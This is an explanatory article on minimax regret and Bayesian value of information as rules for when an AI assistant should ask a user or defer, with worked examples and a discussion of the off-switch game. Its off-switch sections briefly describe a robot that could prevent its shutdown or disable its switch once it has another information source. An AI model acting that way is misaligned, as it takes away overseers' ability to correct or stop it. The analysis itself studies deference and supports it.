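# Minimax regret as a rule for when an AI should ask or defer to a human

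## Regret, unknown preferences and the option of asking

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing among options when the chooser cannot say how likely the relevant possibilities are. The chooser works out the most that each option could fall short of the best alternative, which is its maximum regret, and takes the option for which this is smallest. Economists and statisticians introduced the rule around 1950 for problems in which facts about the world were unknown. Artificial intelligence researchers later applied it to programs that are uncertain about the wishes of the person they act for. Such a program can act, do nothing, ask the person a question, or defer, which means letting the person's answer decide whether the action goes ahead. The maximum regret that remains is a measure of what the program risks by not asking.

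### What the system does not know

Decision theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. A system that recommends products or books travel rarely has this function for its user. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, explain that a complete assessment is usually impractical because every rating or comparison takes the user time and mental effort. Users also find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and behavioural research suggests that people often construct some of those preferences while they are choosing. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore treat the "true" utility function as a methodological convenience. They also think good assessment is becoming more important because recommenders, which once only made suggestions,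 have begun to act for their users.

There are two common ways to represent this ignorance. The first is a feasible set U, which contains every utility function consistent with what the system has been told so far, without assigning probabilities to them. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), each answer from the user adds a linear constraint on the parameters of the utility function, and U contains the functions that satisfy all the constraints. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, also allow constraints from a domain expert's initial bounds or from the user's observed behavior. The second is a prior, a probability distribution P over the possible utility functions, which the system updates by Bayes's rule as answers come in.

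A system with a feasible set of utility functions and a system with a prior over them use the answer to a query, or question to the user, differently. Suppose the system asks whether the utility of some outcome is greater than a level l, as in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012). If the user says yes, a system with a feasible set deletes every function that puts the outcome at l or below, and doesn't assign probabilities to the functions that remain. A system with a prior shifts probability towards the functions that fit the answer. It can also allow for a careless answer by leaving some probability on the others.

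A prior carries more information, but someone has to supply it. Assigning equal probabilities does not remove that need. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, point out that having no idea which hypothesis holds is very different from believing that all are equally likely.

### From a utility table to a regret table

Suppose a booking assistant must choose between two hotels, and only two utility functions remain possible. Under u₁, the user mainly wants to be near the city centre. Under u₂, the user mainly wants quiet, and neither hotel is very good. The numbers are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

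| Option | Utility under u₁ | Utility under u₂ | Regret under u₁ | Regret under u₂ | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station hotel | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lakeside hotel | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Best available | 10 | 3 | | | |

A hotel's regret under a utility function is the highest entry in that function's column minus the hotel's own entry. Under u₁ the best hotel is worth 10, so the lakeside hotel has a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. Under u₂ the best is worth 3, so the station hotel has a regret of 3 − 2 = 1.

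In general, let M be the menu, the set of options against which regret is measured. The regret of option x, for a user whose utility function is u, is the utility lost by choosing x instead of the best option on the menu:

R(x, u) = [max over y in M of u(y)] − u(x)

The maximum regret of x is its largest regret across the whole feasible set:

MR(x, U) = max over u in U of R(x, u)

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves, and the rule of the same name picks the option that achieves it:

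MMR(U) = min over x in M of MR(x, U)

In the table the minimax regret is 1 and the assistant books the station hotel. (It could do slightly better if it could choose by a weighted coin, but we ignore that possibility here.) Regan and Boutilier describe the calculation as a game in which the system picks an option, knowing that an imaginary adversary will then pick the feasible utility function under which that option has the most regret. The system's choice guarantees that no other option could have been better by more than MMR(U), provided the true utility function is in U.

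That guarantee applies only to the current decision, and the assistant may still not know the user's preferences. If one hotel were best under every remaining utility function, its maximum regret would be zero even though the assistant did not know which function was the true one. A regret bound for one set of policies also does not generally carry over to another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) departs from the standard approach for this reason. It aims to recover each stakeholder's utilities in a form that can be combined and reused as the available policies change.

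Maximin is the older and more pessimistic worst-case rule. It ignores the best available alternative and picks the option whose lowest possible utility is highest:

max over x in M of [min over u in U of u(x)]

Here it selects the lakeside hotel, whose worst utility is 3, over the station hotel, whose worst utility is 2. This protects the user from a possible loss of 1 but risks a loss of 7.

Maximin can also lead an agent to ignore free information, which is an important defect for a system able to ask questions. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one means a loss of 1 unit of utility either way. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it is not. Under maximin the owner throws it away, because −1 is better than −10. If he is then offered a free test that a defective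 ladder might occasionally pass, any plan that involves using the ladder after a pass still has a worst case below −1, so he throws the ladder away whatever the test shows.

Minimax regret gives a different result. Discarding the ladder has a regret of 2 if it was sound, and using it has a regret of 9 if it was defective. Suppose the test errs one time in ten in either direction. An owner who follows it has an average regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound, so his worst-case average regret falls from 2 to 0.9 and the test is worth having. The same arithmetic applies when an AI is unsure of a person's preference and can ask about it.

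An option can also be a whole plan. A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequential task using states, the actions possible in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Regan and Boutilier apply the three definitions above to MDPs, replacing hotels with policies and possible utility functions with possible reward functions.

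### Worst case and average

A system with a prior normally chooses by expected utility, the average utility of an option weighted by the probability of each utility function:

EU(x) = sum over u of P(u) · u(x)

Such a system would make the same choice if it minimized expected regret instead of maximizing expected utility, so the use of regret is not what distinguishes a minimax-regret system from it. Suppose u₁ has probability p in the hotel example. The station hotel then has an expected utility of 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, and the lakeside hotel has 3, so the station hotel is better whenever p is above 1/8. The station hotel has an expected regret of 1 − p and the lakeside hotel has 7p, which gives the same threshold.

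The agreement holds for any menu and any single prior under which these averages are finite. Write out the expected regret of x:

ER(x) = sum over u of P(u) · [max over y in M of u(y)] − EU(x)

The first term is the average utility of someone who always knew the user's preferences and chose accordingly. It is the same for every x, so the option with the lowest expected regret is also the one with the highest expected utility. Halpern and Leung call this result well known and cite a published proof.

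So the two approaches differ only in that expected utility takes an average and minimax regret takes a maximum. If p is 0.05, the expected-utility system books the lakeside hotel. The minimax-regret system still books the station hotel, because a maximum gives a 5 per cent possibility as much weight as a 95 per cent one.

Halpern and Leung also describe a rule for a system that has a set of priors it considers reasonable. The system computes each option's expected regret under every prior in the set, then picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. This is expected-utility maximisation when the set contains one prior, and it gives the same ranking as minimax regret when the set contains every possible prior. The disagreement between supporters of the two rules can therefore be read partly as one about how much probabilistic information the system has.

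A prior also puts a value on asking. Write V(P) for the expected utility of the best option under P, and Pᵣ for the distribution after the user gives response r. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a query q, as *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it, is the average value of the best choice after the answer minus its value before:

EVOI(q) = [sum over r of P(r | q) · V(Pᵣ)] − V(P)

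If p is 1/2, the best the assistant can do without asking is book the station hotel, with an expected utility of 6. Suppose it asks which kind of user it is dealing with and gets a truthful answer. Half the time it books a hotel worth 10 and half the time one worth 3, an average of 6.5, so the EVOI is 0.5. This equals the station hotel's expected regret at p = 1/2, because the EVOI of an answer that would reveal the utility function completely is always the lowest expected regret among the available options. If p rises to 0.95, the EVOI drops to 0.05, while the minimax regret stays at 1.

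EVOI does not account for the downsides of asking a question. *Active Collaborative Filtering*, which deals with systems that recommend products based on users' ratings, counts delay, bandwidth and cognitive burden as downsides and has the system ask when the expected benefit outweighs them. The formula above is also myopic, since it values each question as if no other would follow. Ideally, the system would plan the whole series of questions, weighing the burden on the user against better decisions. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* treats this as a sequential decision problem but then uses the myopic version, as most work in the field does.

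### Origin of the rule and of the word

Halpern and Leung credit minimax regret to two people working around the same time, Niehans and Savage. Niehans, an economist, wrote about how prices form when expectations are uncertain, in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948). Savage came to the rule through the work of Abraham Wald, who had built a general theory of statistical decisions on a worst-case rule. Wald stated his rule in terms of negative income, which makes it maximin. In conversation, he told Savage that the version using shortfalls was Savage's invention and that he was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage claimed little originality, because the two versions coincide when the best act in every state yields exactly zero, and Wald had regarded such problems as typical.

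Savage called the shortfall "loss". Some of his contemporaries already called it "regret", but he thought that word was too charged with emotion and might suggest that people eventually find out how much they lost by their mistake. "Regret" still became the usual term, but here it means a difference between two utilities, which exists whether or not anybody feels it or learns of it. Economists and psychologists also study regret as a feeling that people anticipate and try to avoid, which is a separate subject. In online learning, where an algorithm makes a long series of choices, "regret" usually means cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all rounds against a benchmark such as the best single action in hindsight. Here, regret concerns one decision (or one policy), and the system computes it in advance across preferences that might be the true ones.

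Savage's book supports Regan and Boutilier's remark that he "suggested (though not endorsed)" minimax regret. In the original 1954 edition, he wrote that a categorical defence of it was "definitely out of the question". He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Accepting and declining the bet have the same maximum regret, so a person following the rule would decide by flipping a fair coin, though almost anyone at the time would have been glad to bet against obsolescence. In the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics he had abandoned.

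Savage did see a case for the rule when the minimax value is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. If a friend with a broker's tip urged another act, Savage could answer that the most he stood to lose by his own choice was a modest, known amount, and that the friend could not claim this for the other act. He thought this reply might hold even when his own probability judgements favoured the other act, since a person may not know those judgements well enough to act on them with confidence.

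Such cases are common, he argued, because people can make observations. An observation typically takes the same resources however its result is used, so when a great deal is at stake, a plan that includes an observation requiring fairly few resources may have a small maximum loss. For a program that acts on a user's behalf, such an observation is often a question to the user.

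## Acting, stopping or asking: what each rule does

A model with one action and one question shows how the rules differ. Suppose an assistant could accept a dinner invitation on a user's behalf but doesn't know whether she wants to go. Accepting is worth G to her if she does and −L if she doesn't. Stopping, which leaves the invitation unanswered, is worth 0 either way. The assistant can also ask her and do as she says. Her answer is accurate, but the interruption lowers her payoff by c either way, so asking is worth G − c if she wants to go and −c if she doesn't.

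Let G and L both be 10 and let c be 4.

| Option | Utility if she wants to go | Utility if she doesn't | Regret if she wants to go | Regret if she doesn't | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 6 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Asking is never the best option in hindsight, because an assistant that already knew her wishes would not need to interrupt her. The best utility is therefore 10 in one case and 0 in the other, and asking falls short of it in both cases by the utility lost by interrupting her. The thresholds that follow are calculated from the rules' definitions and are not findings about how any existing assistant behaves.

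### When each rule leads to a question

Under maximin the assistant stops, because the worst utility is −10 for accepting, −4 for asking and 0 for stopping. Changing the numbers makes no difference as long as asking lowers utility by some amount c, since the worst result of asking is then −c, which is below 0. If c were 0, asking would only tie with stopping. The assistant would let a very good invitation lapse to avoid even a one-second interruption.

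Under minimax regret it asks. The maximum regrets of accepting, stopping and asking are L, G and c, and asking has the smallest of them whenever

c < min(G, L)

An assistant with a prior needs one more number, the probability p that the user wants to go. The expected utilities are:

EU(accept) = pG − (1 − p)L

EU(stop) = 0

EU(ask) = pG − c

Asking beats stopping when c is below pG, and it beats accepting when c is below (1 − p)L. It is the best of the three when both conditions hold:

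c < min(pG, (1 − p)L)

The right-hand side is the EVOI of the question. If the assistant would otherwise have stopped, the answer helps only if the user wants to go, which has probability p and is worth G. If it would otherwise have accepted, the answer helps only if the user doesn't want to go, which has probability 1 − p, and it then saves L. With G and L at 10 and c at 4, the Bayesian assistant asks when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, stops when p is lower, and accepts when p is higher.

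At p = 0.9 the two rules choose differently. Accepting has an expected utility of 8 and asking has 5, so the assistant that minimises maximum regret gives up 3 units on average to ask a question whose answer it could have guessed. It gives up the same amount at p = 0.1, where stopping is worth 0 and asking is worth −3. The loss at p = 0.9 is real if that is a good estimate. But if the assistant believes p is 0.9 when the right figure is 0.3, accepting has an expected utility of −4 and asking has −1, so asking is better for the user by 3 units. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on where p came from.

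Because the threshold is min(G, L), the assistant's willingness to ask depends only on the smaller of the gain and the loss. Suppose the action is deleting an old folder, with a gain of 10 if the user wants it gone and a loss of 1,000 if she doesn't. The maximum regrets are 1,000 for deleting, 10 for leaving the folder alone and c for asking. The assistant asks if c is 9, but leaves the folder alone without asking if c is 12, and would do the same if the possible loss were a million. The larger loss keeps it from deleting without asking, but doesn't make it more willing to ask. If the gain were 1,000 and the loss 10, the assistant would delete the folder without asking when c is 12.

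The Bayesian assistant also never asks about the folder when the cost of asking exceeds 10, because pG cannot exceed G. But at a cost of 4 it asks for any p between 0.4 and 0.996, a much wider range than in the invitation example. It asks even when it is 99 per cent sure of approval, because acting without approval would cause such a large loss.

### Choosing at random between accepting and stopping

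So far the assistant has had to choose one option outright. Suppose it can also accept with probability q and stop otherwise, as if by tossing a weighted coin. Its regret, averaged over the toss, is then (1 − q)G if the user wants to go and qL if she doesn't. Raising q lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at q = G/(G + L), and both are then

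GL/(G + L)

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives this formula for any choice between two options when it is unclear which is better. He also notes that without randomising, the lowest achievable maximum regret is the smaller of the two options' maximum regrets, which is always higher than the maximum regret under the formula. In the invitation example, flipping a fair coin gives a maximum regret of 5, compared with 10 for either option alone.

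The coin toss has a lower maximum regret than either acting or stopping outright, so an assistant that can randomise asks only if c is below GL/(G + L), which is 5 in the example. Adding some chance of asking to the coin toss does not help, because the maximum regret is then at best a weighted average of c and GL/(G + L), which cannot be lower than both.

The threshold falls more when the stakes are similar. The old threshold divided by the new one equals 1 + (smaller stake / larger stake), so the threshold halves when G and L are equal and barely changes when they are very different. For the folder, it drops only from 10 to about 9.9.

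The coin makes no difference under the other two rules. Any chance of accepting lowers the worst-case expected utility below 0, so stopping is still the maximin choice. The expected utility of a coin toss is an average of the expected utilities of the options it mixes, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Manski makes the more general point that someone who maximises expected welfare never needs to randomise.

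With G and L at 10, the recommendations at several costs are:

| Cost of asking | Maximin | Minimax regret, no coin | Minimax regret, coin allowed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stop | Ask | Ask | Ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 4 | Stop | Ask | Ask | Ask if p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 6 | Stop | Ask | Toss a fair coin | Never ask |
| 12 | Stop | Accept or stop (a tie) | Toss a fair coin | Never ask |

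The row for a cost of 6 shows a problem with minimax regret. Asking is now worth 4 if the user wants to go and −6 if she doesn't. Its maximum regret is 6, compared with 10 for accepting or stopping, so an assistant that can't randomize asks. But a fair coin toss between accepting and stopping is worth 5 if she wants to go and −5 if she doesn't, which is 1 unit better than asking in both cases. There is also no prior p that makes asking the best choice, because its cost would have to be no more than min(10p, 10(1 − p)), which never exceeds 5. These two defects always occur together in this model. Once c exceeds GL/(G + L), the best coin toss beats asking under both preferences, and no value of p makes asking the best choice.

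Utilities in this theory already take account of a person's attitude to risk, so the user ranks a coin toss worth 5 equally with a certain outcome worth 5. If the numbers are right, she would rather the assistant tossed the coin than interrupted her, whichever way her wishes lie. This is true even though the coin's guarantee is only an average. She loses 10 if the coin comes up "accept" and she didn't want to go, whereas she never loses more than 6 if the assistant asks. That larger possible loss is a reason to ask only if the numbers are wrong, for instance because they leave out that she values being consulted or dislikes having her evenings decided by lot, and in that case the payoffs should be corrected.

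Halpern and Leung remark that an agent may find it difficult to randomise, or may be unable to produce the particular probability it needs. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that laws or norms of equal treatment often prevent a planner from giving different treatments to people who are alike in every relevant respect. A company might reasonably have a similar rule against leaving its customers' affairs to chance. An assistant under such a rule will ask at costs between 5 and 10 because it can't use the coin, even though the answer is still worth no more than 5 on any prior.

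### The least favourable prior

Regan and Boutilier's imaginary adversary, who picks the user preference that gives the system's choice the most regret, helps to explain the number GL/(G + L). If the assistant decides by tossing a coin that the adversary cannot see, the adversary's best reply is to choose at random too. The adversary then makes the user want to go with some probability p, which has the same form as a prior. The least favourable prior is the one under which expected regret is highest when the assistant makes its best reply.

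Without a question, the best reply leaves an expected regret of min(pG, (1 − p)L). In the invitation example this is 2 at p = 0.2 and 3 at p = 0.7. It peaks where pG equals (1 − p)L, which is at

p* = L/(G + L)

and its value there is GL/(G + L). Since min(pG, (1 − p)L) is also the most that a Bayesian assistant would pay to ask, GL/(G + L) is the highest price that any prior could justify. An assistant that minimises maximum regret and can randomise therefore asks in just those cases where at least one prior would support asking.

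Statisticians use the same connection to find minimax rules. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) describes a "guess-and-verify" method, which involves guessing the least favourable prior, finding the best decision under it, and checking that the expected regret under the prior equals that decision's worst-case regret. In the invitation example without a question, the guess is p = 1/2. The lowest expected regret under that prior is 5, and the fair coin never has an expected regret above 5, so no rule has a lower worst-case regret. If a question costing 4 is added, asking has an expected regret of 4 at p = 1/2, while accepting and stopping both have 5, so asking is the only best reply. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) relies on a basic fact about such games, which is that if a decision is the only best reply to a least favourable prior, it is the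 only minimax solution. Asking is therefore the only minimax-regret choice at that cost, even when randomising is allowed.

The least favourable prior makes the decision as hard as possible by giving the two mistakes equal expected regret. It isn't necessarily the prior most likely to end in harm. For the folder with a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, p* is about 0.99, so the adversary makes it almost certain that the user wants the deletion. At a lower p, the assistant could leave the folder alone with little expected regret. A similar balance appears when choosing between two medical treatments using trial data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates a 2009 result by the economist Jörg Stoye, whose proof uses a prior that puts probability one half on each of two states, with the treatments' success rates swapped between them.

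Minimax regret thus makes the assistant behave like a Bayesian whose evidence gives acting and stopping equal expected value. This is sensible when the assistant has no evidence about its user. But when it has a long record of her choices, the rule ignores useful evidence unless the record has narrowed the feasible set.

A related problem from economics shows more clearly how a system can combine the rule with evidence. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a researcher who has a noisy estimate of a policy's effect on welfare. The researcher can recommend the policy, recommend the status quo, or pay for a follow-up study and decide afterwards. Under minimax regret, the researcher recommends the policy if the estimate is sufficiently positive, recommends the status quo if it is sufficiently negative, and commissions the study if it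 is in between. The main result concerns the study's break-even cost, which Epanomeritakis and Viviano call the abstention value or A-value. The researcher should commission the study if it costs less than this and decide at once if it costs more. In the invitation example, the equivalent figure is 5 for an assistant that can randomise.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated A-values for 42 evaluations of programmes that give people cash without conditions, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the first. The median break-even cost was about $3,500 and the mean was $310,000. If each follow-up study cost $500,000, more research would be justified under the rule for only three of the programmes. So an AI following a regret rule doesn't have to ask indiscriminately when it can use good evidence.

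They also compared the A-value with an empirical Bayes method, which estimates a prior from the whole collection of studies. Where a programme's own estimate was imprecise, the empirical Bayes method relied mostly on that prior, and more data were unlikely to change its recommendation. The A-value tended to favour further study in those cases. This is the same disagreement as at p = 0.9. A confident prior makes a question look pointless, and how far to trust that conclusion depends on whether the prior suits the case.

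### A delivery robot that can check its load

Halpern and Leung's running example has the same structure. A bakery's robot is taking 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet when it falls down a flight of stairs. The robot doesn't know whether the stairs are ten or fifteen feet high. The shorter fall breaks one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, and the longer fall breaks ten, which the client won't. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and count the broken cupcakes before deciding. Counting is completely reliable but reduces utility by 4,999 units.

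| Option | Utility if 1 broken | Utility if 10 broken | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot is uncertain about the cupcakes rather than the client's preferences, and it looks in a box where the assistant would ask a person. The arithmetic is the same. G and L are 10,000 and c is 4,999, so minimax regret recommends checking, as Halpern and Leung say. The cost of checking is far below the threshold of 10,000 for a robot that must make a definite choice, but only 1 unit below the threshold of 5,000 for a robot that can randomise. Halpern and Leung themselves list an even mixture of continuing and going back, with a maximum regret of 5,000, though they use it to make a different point about the axioms that regret satisfies. If checking had cost 5,001, a robot that couldn't randomise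 would still have checked, although the mixture would have been better whatever the state of the cupcakes.

Halpern and Leung use the example to question the use of a single prior. If both heights are equally likely, checking maximises expected utility. If the robot assigns the shorter fall a probability of 0.51, it should continue, and if it assigns the longer fall 0.51, it should go back. They ask what makes any of these choices the right one. Under the Bayesian threshold, checking is best only when the probability of the shorter fall is between 0.4999 and 0.5001.

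The example is therefore less damaging to priors than it first appears. The range of probabilities at which the robot checks is narrow because checking lowers utility by almost exactly the most that any prior could justify. If checking lowered utility by 1,000, a Bayesian robot would check at every probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so a small error in the prior would rarely change its decision. The consequences of a slightly wrong prior are also small. At 0.51, continuing has an expected utility of 200 and checking has 101, a difference of 99 when the outcomes are 20,000 apart. This leaves Halpern and Leung's objection to treating ignorance as equal probabilities.

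### The off-switch game

The best-known argument that uncertainty about preferences leads an AI to defer uses expected utility and assumes that asking loses no utility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that could prevent a human from switching it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It moves first and has three options. It can carry out an action *a* without giving the human a chance to intervene, which yields the action's utility U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

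The off-switch game applies whenever an agent can hand a decision to a human, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. The game is the invitation model with c = 0 and a distribution over U instead of two possible values.

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense of allowing the action exactly when U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, by comparing waiting with the better of its other two options. Waiting gives the human U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. The incentive is therefore

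Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

A little rearrangement gives the form that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use in their first theorem:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, with some probability of each, both terms are above 0 and waiting is strictly best. When U can only be G or −L, the formula becomes min(pG, (1 − p)L), which is the Bayesian threshold for the invitation.

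Δ is thus the EVOI of learning whether the human wants the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their reasoning is "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has a non-negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces that theorem to the statistician I. J. Good. Good showed in 1967 that an agent can never expect to do worse by learning before it chooses, provided that it maximises expected utility, is certain to update by Bayes's rule and loses no utility in the act of learning.

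Two variations in the original paper show that the robot's incentive to wait comes from information, not from respect for the switch. If the response were independent of U, as when lightning trips the switch, waiting would yield a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the robot were certain of U, it would learn nothing from a rational human's response, so Δ would be 0 and waiting would be only as good as its best alternative.

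Neth illustrates the theorem with an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. A personal assistant called Rob is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and he thinks its utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits for her answer, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, with an average utility of 30, so deferring is worth 18 and Δ, the incentive to defer, is 8. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so Rob still defers, as the theorem implies, but the incentive is only 0.5.

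Whether an incentive of 0.5 is large enough to make Rob ask depends on the cost of asking. With a cost c, he defers only if Δ is greater than c, so in the second case an interruption costing 1 unit is enough to make him book without asking. The theorem guarantees the sign of the incentive but not its size. For this reason, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) include the cost of a message in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, where the human sends the robot messages about her preferences.

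Under minimax regret, Rob can give up much more utility to ask a question. Suppose he knows the range of possible utilities but has no probabilities. If he books outright, his maximum regret is the size of the loss at the bottom of the range. If he does nothing, it is the gain at the top. The thresholds for the invitation therefore apply, with G set to that gain and L to the size of that loss.

| Possible utility of the hotel | Highest cost at which Rob asks: even prior | Minimax regret, coin allowed | Minimax regret, no coin |
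|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 9 | 10 |

Part of the gap comes from how each rule summarises the possible utilities. Wängberg and colleagues show that a Bayesian robot needs only a few statistics of its belief, whatever the belief's shape. With a rational human, these are the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive and the average when it is negative. Minimax regret uses the extremes instead of the averages. Alice's worst possible reaction to the hotel sets the threshold even if Rob has good reason to think it unlikely, so the result depends heavily on which preferences are included in the feasible set.

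Sometimes there is no largest possible gain or loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues often assume that the robot's belief follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If its average is 0, Δ is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so the robot would accept a moderate loss in order to ask. But the distribution gives some probability to arbitrarily large gains and losses. A robot that ignored the probabilities and treated all those values as possible would have unlimited maximum regret from both acting and stopping, so it would accept any finite loss in order to ask.

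Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers about this kind of ineffectiveness. They considered a designer who tries to strengthen the incentive to defer, Δ, by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Δ rose, but past a certain point the robot became less useful to its customers. It was most valuable to them when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. When there is a well-founded prior, minimax regret makes a system underconfident by design. The rule looks more attractive when the prior is a guess, since a badly chosen prior can also make the system overconfident and lead it to act without asking.

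A further worry, which Neth points out, is that Good's theorem no longer protects deference if an agent abandons expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes turn down free information because it might mislead them. Savage's ladder is an example under maximin, but the worry does not apply to minimax regret in the invitation model. If the answer is free and truthful, it cannot mislead the agent, so asking has zero regret, while accepting and stopping still have regrets of L and G.

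### The argument for regret-based deference

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) says a small maximum regret is desirable because a rule with this property is close to optimal in every possible state. Someone who finds this persuasive, and who thinks nobody can supply a trustworthy prior, can argue from four premises that an AI should ask a human.

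1. **The user's true preferences are in the feasible set, and all the utility functions in the set share a scale.** If the true preferences are missing, the calculated maximum regret may be smaller than her actual loss. If the scales differ, comparing a regret of 10 under one utility function with a regret of 10 under another has no meaning.

2. **The answer is reliable.** The user knows what she wants, says so, and the assistant understands her. She must also know enough about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) contains an example in which the AI and a rational human each have information that the other lacks, and the AI does best by sometimes acting without deferring.

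3. **The menu does not change.** Accepting, stopping and asking are the only options, and accepting and stopping are both still available after she answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own model, in which the human's response is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

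4. **The assistant knows the cost of asking, and the cost does not depend on the answer.** Epanomeritakis and Viviano make the same assumption about their follow-up study. It leaves out any benefit lost while waiting, because that loss depends on whether the policy works. If the host gives the user's place to someone else before she replies, the delay costs her something only if she wanted to go. The maximum regret of asking is then the larger of the two possible costs.

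Under these premises, asking limits the user's loss to c, while accepting without asking could lose her L and stopping without asking could lose her G. The assistant should therefore ask whenever c is below GL/(G + L). If it cannot randomise, under minimax regret it should also ask when c is between that value and the smaller of G and L. In that range, the only reason to ask is the guarantee that she loses no more than c, since no estimate of what she wants would justify the interruption.

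## Asking until the worst-case loss is acceptable

One accurate answer settled the dinner invitation. But someone renting a car or a flat has preferences over many features, and each answer reveals only a small part of them, so a system that helps her choose has to decide after every answer whether to ask again. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compares several ways of picking questions that reduce minimax regret quickly. *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies the approach to products with billions of possible configurations.

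### The elicitation loop

The system starts with a feasible set U, which may contain only rough bounds on how much the user values each feature. It then works through these steps:

1. For every pair of options x and y, compute the pairwise maximum regret, which is the most utility the user could lose by getting x instead of y: PMR(x, y, U) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)].
2. Take the largest of these figures for each option x, which is MR(x, U).
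3. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret, MMR(U).
4. If MMR(U) is below a tolerance τ, recommend that option and stop.
5. Otherwise ask a question, add the answer to U as a constraint, and go back to step 1.

An accurate answer can only remove utility functions from U, so no option's maximum regret can rise, and neither can the minimax regret.

The question may be a comparison, such as "Do you prefer this car to that one?" Boutilier and colleagues mostly use bound questions, which ask whether some utility is above a level q. These can also be phrased as a choice between a given car and a gamble that yields the best possible car with probability q and the worst possible car otherwise. If the worst car has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, preferring the given car means its utility is at least q.

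The loop needs numerical utilities even when the outcomes are certain. The system could infer from a ranking that the user might prefer another car, but not how much she would lose by missing it, so it couldn't determine whether another question was worthwhile.

### Three options and two questions

Suppose a tenant is choosing between three flats. Let w, from 0 to 1, be how much she cares about a short commute as opposed to quiet. Flat A is worth 10w to her, flat B 10(1 − w) and flat C 6.

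If the system recommends A and w turns out to be 0, she gets 0, but B would have given her 10. B has the same problem when w is 1. C is never more than 4 worse than the best flat, so the minimax regret is 4 and the system would recommend C if it had to choose now.

It asks her to compare A with B, and she prefers A. This means that w is at least 0.5. B can no longer beat A, and C can beat it by at most 6 − 5 = 1, so the system now recommends A with a maximum regret of 1. (A weighted coin between A and C would reduce this to 0.8, but here the system has to recommend a single flat.)

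The system then asks her to compare A with C. If she prefers A, w is at least 0.6 and A is the best flat. If she prefers C, w is between 0.5 and 0.6 and C is the best. The minimax regret is 0 in both cases.

| Option | Maximum regret at the start | After "A over B" | After "A over B" and "A over C" | After "A over B" and "C over A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
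| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The system still doesn't know w at the end, only which side of 0.5 and 0.6 it falls on.

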